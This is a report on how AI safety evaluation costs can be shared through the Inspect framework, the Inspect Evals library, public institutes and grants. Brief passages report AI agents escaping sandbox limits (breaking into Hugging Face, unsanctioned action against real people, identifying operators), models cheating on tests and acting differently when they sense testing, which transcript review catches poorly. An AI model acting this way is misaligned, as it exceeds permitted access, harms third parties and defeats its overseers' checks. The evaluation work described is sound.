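# Sharing the cost of AI safety evaluation: open tools, consortia, public institutes and grants

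## What a safety evaluation costs and which parts can be shared

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can or will do something harmful, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model. Governments, universities and a few specialist organisations run them too, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. The tests are expensive, and much of the work is the same whoever does it. If ten organisations separately test whether a model can hack, they will write ten sets of hacking tasks, though one good set might have served them all.

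People have tried to share the cost of AI safety evaluation through free software, common libraries of tests, an industry consortium, public leaderboards, government testing institutes, joint exercises between countries, and grants. How much each can save depends on which part of the cost it reduces.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A team that wants to know whether a new model could help an inexperienced attacker break into a company's network first has to turn that worry into something it can measure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023 to test advanced models, described its method in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). It starts with risk modelling, which means tracing the routes by which a capability, such as writing working attack code, could lead to harm, and then designs tests along those routes. If the feared attacker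 is a novice, the prompts should read like a novice's. The tests also have to cover the whole route, because UK AISI found that a model's performance varies greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

Then someone writes the tasks. A common format for hacking is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the team hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and the model passes if it finds the flag. Chemistry and biology questions rarely have such a clear sign of success, so an expert writes an open question and a rubric, a list of what a full or partial answer must contain. The team also needs a baseline, often human scores on the same tasks, to judge whether 10% is a strong result or a weak one.

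To test a model's hacking ability, a team builds a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model can attack targets without touching real systems. The team also needs a way to log and control its calls to the model, and computers to run everything on. UK AISI wrote in 2026 that much of this infrastructure is "developed from scratch by every team that attempts serious evaluation". If the sandbox is weak, the model can damage real systems. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test in July 2026.

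The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. A model with a poor prompt and no tools may fail at something that a determined attacker could get it to do. So the team rewrites prompts, adds tools, raises the amount of reasoning the model does, and sometimes trains the model further or removes its safeguards. If the team tunes its prompts on the same tasks it later reports results on, it overfits and the score comes out too high. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and public bodies, recommends using two to five tasks for first experiments and 70–80% for tuning, and leaving the remaining 20–30% untouched until the final run. UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that elicitation methods transfer poorly between models and tasks.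 An organisation that borrows a test therefore still has to do much of this step again for its own model.

The run itself is mostly waiting and paying. An evaluation framework, such as Inspect, which UK AISI provides for free, is software that gives the model its tasks, runs its tools, scores its answers and records everything. The team first runs a small batch to catch bugs, then the full set, preferably several times, since a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

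A grader, which can be a rule, a person or another model, then decides which answers pass. A rule that checks for the flag costs almost nothing, but human graders are expensive. Members of MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2024 that a good human rating often costs tens of dollars per response and that a thorough test set may hold tens of thousands of prompts. At $20 a response, grading one model once on 20,000 prompts would cost $400,000. This makes it appealing to use a second model as the grader, though someone still has to compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones.

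The score can still be too high or too low, so the team reads transcripts, the full records of what the model was asked, wrote and did. The score may be too high because the model found the answer online or in a solution file left in the sandbox. It may be too low because the model refused a task it could do, or because the company serving it had misconfigured something. A model may also behave differently when cues in the prompt suggest a test, without mentioning that it noticed. Reading transcripts catches cheating and refusals much more reliably than it catches this change in behavior.

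The last step is the report, which gives the score with its margin of uncertainty, the exact model version and the settings. UK AISI drafts much of it before it has access to the model, so that reviewers have time to object. It estimated in 2024 that a light automated evaluation takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, while a deep one, in which experts probe the model by hand, can take several weeks of testing.

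### Build, maintenance and run cost

The expense falls into three parts. Build cost covers everything up to the first usable version: the risk model, the tasks, the rubrics, the baselines and the sandbox. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems). The new version would need unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, with the Russian and North Korean governments among the bidders. Ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone had written a task.

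Maintenance cost is the cost of keeping a test working and worth running. Bugs need fixing, but the larger problem is that tests become less informative over time. Esposito and Zhang (2026) model this in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They give a test item's power to tell models apart as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has leaked into training data or become predictable to developers. The function φ peaks when difficulty and ability match. As models improve, easy items no longer distinguish between them, and new items must be harder, so they cost more to write. This formula applies to ranking models. A safety test that checks only whether a model has crossed a fixed danger threshold should stay useful for longer, though leaked items damage it in the same way.

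Run cost is the price of putting one model through a test once, and it depends as much on the model as on the test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) reports one estimate, at April 2025 prices, that a run of the hacking benchmark Cybench cost $197 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1. Tests of agents, meaning models that act over many steps with tools, cost more than question-and-answer tests because every step needs at least one call to the model and a task can run for dozens of steps. Developing an agent can also take dozens of full runs, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025) estimates that thorough testing at the frontier costs millions of dollars a year, while the cost of reaching any given score falls 9- to 900-fold annually. Waiting for tests to become cheap is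 risky because the dangerous abilities they measure will by then be cheap to use.

Experts and outside evaluators are also scarce, and money alone does not buy them. Few people know how models fail and can also write a hard question about pathogens and design a fair test, and the training takes years. Esposito and Zhang studied pay on micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation work. After they allowed for field, credentials and experience, the pay premium over people's main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data deserve some caution because micro1 sells this labour, but the direction is unsurprising. Of the few outside evaluators, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private ones, and UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards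 and Innovation (CAISI) among the public ones.

The second is access to unreleased models. To find out what a model can do, UK AISI wants a version without the trained-in refusals, the ability to switch off safeguards and train the model further, and enough time. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes get days instead of the weeks they used to get, and often share a single connection with a usage cap. Companies grant all this voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher. The law is beginning to address this. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the audit covers compliance with the act, which is narrower than open access to the model.

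### The arithmetic of sharing

Suppose N organisations want to test the same model for the same danger. The test has a build cost B, a maintenance cost M and a run cost R. An organisation that adopts another's test also pays an adaptation cost a to fit it to its own systems. The table gives the total cost under three arrangements, first as a formula and then with invented numbers (N = 10, B = $300,000, M = $100,000 and a = $20,000). The last two columns differ only in the run cost.

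| Arrangement | Total cost | R = $40,000 | R = $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works apart | N(B + M + R) | $4.4m | $8.0m |
| Everyone shares the test | B + M + N(a + R) | $1.0m | $4.6m |
| Everyone shares the results | B + M + R | $0.44m | $0.8m |

Sharing the test saves $3.4 million in both columns, because the organisations split the cost of building and maintaining one test, whatever each run costs. That saving is 77% of the bill when runs are cheap and about 43% when they are expensive. As safety tests move from questions to long agent tasks, which cost more to run, sharing the test alone saves a smaller share of the total.

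Shared software saves even less than a shared test. A good framework lowers the adaptation cost and the part of the build cost spent on supporting code, and those savings are worth having. According to UK AISI, Apollo Research gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that would have taken it months to build. But a framework doesn't lower the run cost, because the model's provider charges for the same amount of computing whoever wrote the software.

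Only shared results bring down the cost of running evaluations. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, describes how a developer pays for a set of runs, an academic group pays again to reproduce part of it, then an auditor and a journalist each pay too, mostly for the same models on the same benchmarks. Each then publishes a single accuracy figure, but another team needs the transcripts, prompts, tools and exact model version to reuse the result.

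However, some of that repetition is worth paying for, because a regulator may have good reason to distrust a developer's own run, and people find mistakes in the first run when somebody else repeats it. The bottom row of the table is therefore better read as a minimum than as a target. The formula also leaves out access, which gives shared results a further advantage. If ten organisations each run a common test on an unreleased model, they need ten permissions to use it, but if they all trust one evaluator's results, only that evaluator needs permission.

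### Free riders and the four payers

Even when sharing saves this much, a shared test may not get funded, because a freely available test is what economists call a public good. One group's use of it leaves just as much for the next, and nobody can be shut out for not paying. Suppose a test costs $400,000 to build and maintain, and each of ten organisations would gain $60,000 from having it (invented figures again). The test is worth making because the total gain is $600,000, but no single organisation would make it. Each does best by waiting for the others to pay, which is called free riding. Esposito and Zhang model this by assuming that a private producer captures only a fraction α of the value that a valid benchmark creates. The producer stops investing once another dollar would return less than a dollar to it, which is well short of the level that would be best for everyone. This result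 follows directly from assuming that α is below one, so it explains why a shortfall should exist but doesn't measure its size. An owner can avoid the problem by keeping the test items private and charging for each run, but then the test is no longer free.

Someone still has to pay for evaluations, and there are four kinds of payer. Taxpayers fund bodies such as UK AISI, which give software away. Members of a consortium such as MLCommons pool money or staff time for a benchmark they all expect to use. Donors fund work that has no customer. For example, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has called for proposals to improve tests of AI capabilities. The developers being tested pay mainly for their own tests and sometimes for other people's.

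*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models, and finds that developers ran 68% of them internally. That figure doesn't measure how much each evaluation cost. The same few outside evaluators appear across developers, and some take money from the companies whose models they help to assess. Evaluators have since proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cover access to the model, contingent pay, and when an evaluator should step aside. Contingent pay is a concern because an evaluator whose fee depends on the result has a motive to bias it.

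## Inspect, the UK government's open evaluation software

Inspect is an evaluation framework that UK taxpayers paid for and anyone can use for free. UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, released it in May 2024. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), this was the first time a state-backed body had led the development of such a platform and released it for wider use. The government hoped that start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments would adopt it. The MIT licence lets anyone copy, change or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. In *Case Study* (2024), Allaire, who led Inspect's development as a staff engineer at the institute, wrote that the code was opened mainly so that outside researchers could check the institute's methods and contribute improvements.

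When the UK AI Security Institute first published Inspect's documentation, the opening example was a quiz about short stories in which people move objects between rooms. The model had to work out where an object was or where somebody would look for it. The current documentation opens with a factual quiz and a hacking challenge, in which the model acts over many steps. A shared framework saves much more work on tests like the hacking challenge, since a quiz needs little more than a program that sends questions and checks answers.

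### One agent task, step by step

To write a test in Inspect, an evaluator supplies a dataset of questions or challenges, a procedure called the solver that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that decides whether the answer passes. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation, *Inspect*, includes a capture-the-flag task that takes about twenty lines of code. In an invented example of such a task, the flag is in a file that only the administrator of a Linux machine can open, and the administrator has left a password in a backup script.

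The dataset for this challenge is a table with one row. The row contains a prompt asking the model to find the flag, the correct flag for the scorer to compare against, and a list of the files that Inspect must copy onto the machine. A full test would have many rows, one for each challenge.

For a quiz, the solver can be a single call that sends the question and collects the reply. A hacking challenge needs an agent, so the evaluator uses Inspect's built-in agent loop. In each round, the model reasons about what to do, calls a tool and reads the result. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

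The evaluator gives the agent two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code. A language model only produces text, so it can't run a command itself. It writes a request to list the files, and Inspect runs the command on the target machine and adds the output to the conversation. The model then writes its next request. A capable model would notice the backup script, ask to read it, find the password and use it to open the protected file.

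The target machine is a sandbox that Inspect starts from a recipe file the evaluator writes. It runs as a Docker container, an isolated environment on an ordinary computer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect itself stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in. The evaluator can therefore keep the access keys for the model's provider, and everything else on the host computer, out of the sandbox.

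Without limits, an agent could try wrong passwords for hours at the evaluator's expense. One version of the task in the documentation stops the agent after 30 messages and allows three submissions. An evaluator can also cap time, money and tokens, the chunks of text that providers bill for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a 2026 finding that raising the cap on computing changes how capable an agent appears. Two teams that run the same challenge with different limits have therefore run different tests, even if both used Inspect.

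The scorer in this task is a rule that passes the model if its submitted answer contains the flag. Inspect can also use a model to grade free-text answers. By default, the model under test grades its own answers, which is a poor default for a safety test, but the evaluator can choose another grader with one setting.

Inspect logs the whole run, including the messages, the tool calls and their outputs, and the evaluator reads the log in a browser-based viewer. If the model failed, the log might show that it found the password but couldn't use it because the evaluator had forgotten to install the command for switching users. In that case, a mistake in the container caused the score of zero, and the evaluator should fix the recipe and run the test again.

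### What the evaluator no longer has to write

For this test the evaluator wrote a prompt, instructions for building the container, the challenge files and a few settings. Inspect supplied the agent loop, the tools, the code that starts the container, the scoring rule, the log and the viewer. It also connects to more than 20 model providers, so testing another company's model means changing one argument in the command. Inspect can run many challenges at once and recover from errors.

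Inspect has to be updated as other companies change their products. The UK AI Security Institute and other contributors recently fixed problems with Claude models failing when an agent's tools changed, Gemini replies stopping too early, and file operations behaving differently under a new version of Docker. A team with its own framework would have had to find and fix each of these itself. Such problems also distort results, because a reply that stops too early can make it look as if the model doesn't know the answer.

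A framework does much less to reduce the cost of running an evaluation, though Inspect can store a model's replies and reuse them when the same call is repeated. A team that changes its scoring rule can rescore old logs without paying for the answers again. UK AISI has also released optstop, a free tool that keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. These savings are limited because a team must still pay for the first full run of a long agent task on a new model.

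Reading the logs is the next bottleneck, because one agent run can produce a very long transcript and a test may have hundreds of runs. Inspect Scout is a free add-on that passes transcripts to a model along with a question. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute, the model answers yes or no to whether a badly configured environment stopped the agent from finishing a capture-the-flag task. That check takes a few lines of code and would flag the missing command in the invented challenge above.

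According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool can also look for refusals and for signs that a model knew it was being tested. It reads logs from Inspect and several other systems, and it lets evaluators compare its verdicts with human labels. That comparison matters because a scanner that misses half the broken runs gives evaluators false confidence in their results. NIST, the standards agency that houses the US government's testing centre, reported that UK AISI built Scout with Meridian Labs and that the centre's staff advised on features.

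Other organisations have also written add-ons. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions* lists Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that summarises transcripts and groups similar ones. CIMO Labs contributed a tool that corrects for errors by model graders. These tools work for every Inspect user because the logs share a format, which may be an underrated benefit of a common framework. Otherwise, each toolmaker would have to write a separate version for each evaluator.

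### The Engineering Playbook

A testing institute needs more than a framework on one researcher's laptop, because dozens of people have to run dangerous tests at the same time, on models from several companies, without overspending or losing track of who did what. In June 2026 UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the whole system it had built over two years, divided into five layers. The guide links to open code where it exists, so some layers are closer to finished software than others.

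| Layer | What it does | What is public | What each user still supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Runs and scores tests | Inspect | Tasks, grading criteria, payment for model calls |
| Isolate | Contains the model under test | Sandbox plugins for several systems | Servers, and a decision on how much containment a test needs |
| Connect | Sits between researchers and model providers, records calls and controls spending | The guide, with code where it exists | Provider accounts and fees |
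| Run | Gives researchers a machine, data, computing power and a way to deploy applications | The guide, with code where it exists | Cloud computing and engineers to run it |
| Scale | Hosts the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download | The guide, with code where it exists | Supercomputer-scale hardware, or time on it |

The institute presents the layers as separable. A small group can use Inspect alone, and a government setting up its own institute can use the five layers as a blueprint. Less of the package is free towards the bottom of the table. A written account of how to host a huge model helps engineers avoid some mistakes, but it doesn't make the hardware cheaper.

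Users of the sandbox plugins still have to judge how much containment a test needs. UK AISI's 2025 toolkit has three plugins. The Docker plugin is the easiest to start with, the Kubernetes plugin simulates more complex environments and adds or removes containers as demand changes, and the Proxmox plugin uses virtual machines, which isolate the model more strongly, for high-risk tests. The toolkit includes a protocol for considering three things separately: which tools the model has, how hard it would be for the model to break out into the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. Tests of whether an agent can escape its sandbox, which UK AISI runs, need a great deal of containment, while a quiz needs almost none.

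UK AISI, which wrote these tools, has itself had trouble with containment. In April 2026 it reported that a sandboxed agent on its research platform had worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed part of its research timeline, despite the initial countermeasures. Later that year it disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. Such incidents can happen without a bug in the sandbox code, because the evaluator decides what the network lets through. A new team that downloads the plugins doesn't get security staff with them, so it would be a mistake to budget only for the software.

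### What users report

The fullest account from a user is Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, which dates from before the institute changed its name in February 2025. Apollo had already built its own framework and run tens of thousands of test samples on it. It worried that switching would mean losing control over design choices, such as its framework's strict checks on the types of data that pass between parts of a program, which Inspect lacked. It also worried that a general tool might be more complicated than a narrow one, that new features would depend on somebody else's priorities, and that moving its existing tests might take weeks and introduce new bugs.

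On the other hand, Apollo had found it "quite painful" to rewrite its tests for the frameworks its partners used. A common framework would make that rewriting unnecessary. Apollo also saw little sense in several organisations each solving the same problems with sandboxes and large-scale runs. It hit various issues during the three-month trial but considered none of them fundamental. Inspect's developers also impressed Apollo, often answering complex questions within minutes or hours and sometimes adding a feature by the next morning.

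UK AISI wrote in 2026 that secure sandboxes and tools for looking inside models had saved Apollo months of work. In its own post, Apollo described these as features it expected Inspect to add, so the saving was still a forecast when Apollo made its decision. The sandboxes arrived in August 2025, and UK AISI helped Apollo adopt them, so the decision seems to have worked out at least in part.

METR tests how well AI agents handle long tasks, and its engineer Mischa Spiegelmock called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. This is good evidence that the framework is useful, but METR needed more than the free software to run tests at scale. It built its own open-source cloud platform on top of Inspect, and it contributes code back so that Inspect can handle larger and more complex runs.

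The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, has used Inspect's logs outside safety testing. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 problems drawn from scientific research. It compares agents on cost as well as accuracy, because an agent can often raise its score by spending more, for example by answering several times and taking a majority vote. Inspect already logs how much each agent uses a model, so the team calculated costs from those logs in a way that doesn't depend on when a run took place.

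CAISI has stated that Inspect is the framework it uses to run evaluations. It had tested too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript, so it used Inspect to build a system in which models search the transcripts for cheating. UK AISI reports that other government institutions have also adopted Inspect and that more than 240 people have contributed to its code. The number of contributors is weak evidence that Inspect has saved work, since one person may have fixed a typo and another may have written a whole sandbox.

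All of this comes from people who chose Inspect and stayed with it, and UK AISI selected some of the quotations itself. Teams that tried it and gave up have less reason to write about it. None of these accounts measures the hours or money saved. As a rough illustration with invented figures, if an organisation takes one engineer-month to move its tests to Inspect and avoids three months of building its own framework, it saves two months, or $40,000 at $20,000 a month. Ten such organisations would together save $400,000, plus whatever they no longer spend each year on maintaining ten frameworks. These savings would be useful but small compared with the cost of thorough testing at the frontier.

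### Other frameworks

Inspect has competitors designed for different kinds of tests. The best known for question-and-answer benchmarks is the LM Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. Researchers use it mostly to run a language model through many standard academic tests at once. It can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each option, without asking the model to write an answer. This works well for open-weight models, but many companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal those probabilities. The Harness may be the better choice for comparing open models on academic benchmarks, but Inspect already provides more of what a team needs to test an agent that attacks a target in a sandbox.

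Inspect faces closer competition in agent testing. Bragg and colleagues compared several suites of agent tests and found that some, including those for OpenHands and AutoGen, tied the tests to the suite's own agents, so anyone testing a different agent must first separate the two. Inspect keeps the task separate from the solver and can run outside agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. But Bragg and colleagues also criticised Inspect Evals, its companion library of ready-made tests, because the tasks lacked a uniform format for general agents despite sharing a framework, and the scores didn't account for cost.

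Inspect's most direct rival in 2026 is probably Harbor, a newer framework from the team behind the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench. Harbor packages each task with its container so that different agents can attempt it. Inspect's developers have responded by making Harbor's tasks run inside Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* lists Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 coding tasks that Inspect users can run this way. As a result, choosing the wrong framework matters less, and less work is wasted than if every test existed in only one format.

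### Who maintains Inspect, and what happens if UK funding ends

Allaire has since left the government and founded Meridian Labs, which now develops Inspect jointly with UK AISI. Anthropic describes Meridian as an AI evaluation nonprofit. In 2026 Anthropic handed Meridian the development of the open-source tool Petri, because it thought people would trust the results more if no AI company controlled it. In Petri, one model acts out scenarios with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for deception and other bad behaviour. Meridian also maintains Scout, while UK AISI remains responsible for the Kubernetes, Proxmox and EC2 sandbox plugins. The EC2 plugin runs tests on Amazon's cloud machines.

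If the UK stopped funding Inspect, people could keep using and developing the copies they had, because the MIT licence can't be withdrawn from them. The code sits in a UK government account on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. The immediate nuisance would be agreeing on a new official home, for which Meridian would be the obvious candidate.

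Upkeep would be the harder problem. Providers constantly change their products, and Inspect is still changing quickly. The version of 20 May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), still carried a beta label. Without regular fixes, evaluations of new models would start to fail in ways that look like low scores. A lapse would be most dangerous in the sandbox plugins, because they isolate the evaluator's real systems from a model that is carrying out attacks.

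Meridian could take over this work if it had the money, but Anthropic's announcement does not name Meridian's funders. Funding for peripheral work on Inspect is precarious. One outside developer worked on Inspect full-time for a month with donations through Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects. His code became the basis for Meridian's packages for Harbor tasks and for sandboxes on the Modal cloud service. For the following month, he planned to ask for "another 10k" until he found long-term funding. The maintainers of Inspect Evals also sought $50,000 through Manifund in 2025 to keep operating while they looked for a wider set of funders.

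Large users could help maintain Inspect. METR and Apollo depend on it and employ engineers who know it, and AI companies could pay for its upkeep at little cost. But free riding is a risk here too, and Inspect would lose some of its independence if it were funded by the companies whose models it is used to test. Anthropic gave Petri away to secure that kind of independence.

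## Keeping a shared library of evaluations working

Inspect Evals is a free library of tests that run in Inspect. Most are published benchmarks that contributors have rewritten for Inspect. UK AISI created the library with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that runs AI safety projects, and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. When it launched in November 2024, Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had each been keeping their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the versions without outside review.

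Inspect Evals had more than 70 evaluations by mid-2025 and more than 120 by May 2026, which together contain over 200 separate tasks. Somebody has to keep each evaluation working, so the library is a good place to see what maintenance requires.

### Porting a published benchmark

A volunteer who ports a benchmark first writes a plan describing what the test covers, how it scores answers and how the volunteer will check the finished version. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, a project manager and another volunteer review the plan before anyone writes code. In 2025 the maintainers ran this process in five-week cohorts, with one manager for five to ten engineers.

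The volunteer then writes the code and its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual components. A unit test might check that a scorer still passes a correct answer with a stray full stop at the end.

Next, somebody reads the transcripts to check that a strong model or a person could complete the tasks. In *ReconBench* (Amanfu, 2026), an Inspect version of a test on signalling networks in the heart, the main failure came from a mismatch in answer format, not weak reasoning. To make long agent runs faster to read, AISI's *Transect* (2026) introduces a free add-on to Inspect Scout that turns a transcript into an interactive report.

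Finally, the volunteer runs a leading model on the new version and checks that its score is within 5% of the original result. Larger gaps are fairly common because papers often leave out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

Volunteers use the whole dataset when they can afford to. Otherwise they often test a random sample, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. The 5% rule is less reliable on a sample that small. If a model scored 70% on the original and the volunteer tries 100 questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A perfect port would miss the original score by more than five points about a quarter of the time, and a faulty port that lowers scores by five points would pass nearly half the time. Agent tests are harder to check because they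 have few tasks and a model may fail all of them, in which case only the transcripts can show whether the port works.

The comparison also needs a published score. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* warns that the maintainers may turn down a test that has no result for at least one leading model. This favours established benchmarks over new safety tests, which often have no such result.

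Putting a test in a public library also lets AI companies train on it. Jay Bailey, the library's technical lead, suggests that authors consider beforehand whether they would be happy with that. He argues that they might be happy with it for a test of moral reasoning but not for one of advanced mathematics.

### Telling a real difference from noise

Repeating a run makes the score less noisy but multiplies the bill. To decide how many repeats are enough, the maintainers take 100 random questions and ask each one ten times. They then calculate how much the answers to the same question vary between attempts (the mean within-item variance, E[σᵢ²]) and how much the questions' average scores differ from one another (the variance of the sample means, Var(x̄), since Inspect calls each question a sample). K runs are enough when

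E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". The rule comes from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

Suppose a model always gets 40 of the 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 40 right half the time. Each question in that last group has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between runs and the rest have none, so the mean within-item variance is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The questions' average scores are 1, 0 and 0.5, and the variance of those averages across all 100 questions is 0.14. With one run, the within-item variance is about 70% of the variance between questions, so one run isn't enough. Averaging five runs reduces it to 0.02, a seventh of the variance between questions.

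In this example, five runs cut the standard error of the overall score from 4.9 points to 4.0. Ten runs would cost twice as much as five and cut it only to 3.9, because most of the remaining error comes from having just 100 questions. If the benchmark has unused questions, the evaluator should spend the money on those first. Many agent benchmarks have none, so repeated runs are often the only option.

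To compare two models, an evaluator can treat their scores as independent or look at the difference on each question. The second method, paired comparison, is usually more precise because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Its standard error is

SE = SD of the differences / √N

where SD is the standard deviation and N is the number of questions. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 questions right and model B gets 62. They give the same result on 88 questions, A alone is right on ten, and B alone is right on two. The differences are therefore 0 for 88 questions, +1 for ten and −1 for two, with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of about 0.34. The standard error is 0.034, and the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from about 1 to 15 points in A's favour. If the evaluator ignored the pairing, the interval would run from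 −5 to 21 points, and A's lead could be chance.

Evaluators often skip these calculations. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a free statistics tool, re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks weren't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines were 40–60% too small, which would make many leaderboard gaps look more certain than they are.

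### The budget in 2025

From January 2025, UK AISI paid Arcadia Impact to manage the library. By September, Arcadia had delivered about £110,000 worth of work, though it could not fully separate this from related work under the same contract. UK AISI then offered £53,000 for September to November, from which Arcadia now had to pay 20% value added tax. Arcadia had asked to grow from 1.5 to 3.0 full-time equivalent staff, but the money covered 1.2.

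The shortage affected routine maintenance. Arcadia had promised to respond to bug reports and proposed code changes within three days. It estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week, to meet its targets more than 80% of the time, and expected to have fewer than 45. It warned that if a lack of money forced it to cut its engineers, most bug fixes and code reviews "would essentially come to a halt".

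So Arcadia sought the $50,000 on Manifund, and the full amount came from regrantors, people who give out a donor's money at their own discretion. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, gave $10,000, and Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave the last $20,000. Hobbhahn thought the library deserved hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars from a large funder, and Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over.

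The grant raised the three-month budget to £90,000, enough for about three staff. With roughly 90 evaluations in the library, that is about £1,000 each per quarter, or £4,000 a year. Ten organisations splitting the cost would pay £36,000 a year each for the whole library. That seems a good deal, so it is striking that a few individuals had to fill the gap. The true cost was higher because volunteers wrote many of the ports unpaid, Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of the volunteer cohorts, and Arcadia paid some contractors from its own funds.

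### What users complained about

Six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI sent Arcadia detailed feedback in September 2025. Some didn't trust the ports and ran their own checks before using them, which is the duplicated work the library was supposed to end. Some evaluations crashed, and others finished but gave misleading scores because a tool was badly configured or a model had cheated undetected. Users often had to edit the library's source code to change a scorer or a sandbox, and they had trouble running hundreds of copies of a test at once.

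Updates to other people's software caused problems too, and some evaluations stopped working entirely when Hugging Face's software moved to version 4.0.0. An update can also change how an evaluation behaves without anyone noticing, which is worse than a crash because people may still report the scores.

Arcadia published these complaints in a request for money, so it had a reason to stress them. It also quoted one UK AISI researcher who called the library "core to the work I do", and another who reported that CAISI had based its version of Cybench on the library's. But similar faults turn up in benchmarks that Arcadia doesn't run. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for coding agents, and found defects in 28 of them, although the benchmark's makers had reviewed the tasks and tried to exploit them before release.

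Of the 28 faulty tasks, 57% had instructions that didn't match the scoring rule. One scorer failed any agent that changed a single byte of a database file, a restriction missing from the instructions. In 43%, something outside the task had changed since release, such as a software package or a website, and in 29% the computing limits were too tight. Some tasks had more than one fault. After the repairs, some agents' scores rose by more than ten percentage points and some shifted by as many as three places in the ranking, though the overall order stayed much the same.

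Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to find possible faults, which could make maintenance cheaper, but the agents still needed supervision. Only 57% of the tasks they flagged were on the final list of repairs, and they missed 29% of the tasks on that list. Cheaper models were especially poor at spotting changes in outside software. Rerunning a known correct solution found these changes more reliably, and it needs no AI judgement.

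### A fix can make old scores useless

After a shared test is repaired, its new scores may no longer be comparable with its old ones. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* describes a scheme for warning users about this. Each task has a version made up of a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect scores, and the letter changes when users have to change how they call the task.

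Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example from MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. When the task moved from version 3-A to 4-B in February 2026, the maintainers raised the time limit to six minutes. In the guide's illustrative figures, GPT-4o scores 0.909 on the old version and GPT-5 scores 0.955 on the new one, but some or all of that gain could come from the extra time. To compare the models on the same version, an evaluator has to pay for another run, either of GPT-4o on the new version or of GPT-5 on the old one. A change that takes a maintainer an hour can therefore require every user to pay for new runs.

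Old results are also hard to check. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) examined 124 evaluations from one snapshot of the library and tried to recompute a published claim for each from the evidence on record. They succeeded for only 14, because the other 110 were missing items such as the models' original answers or the graders' decisions. Most of the tests could presumably be run again, but a new run can't confirm an old result.

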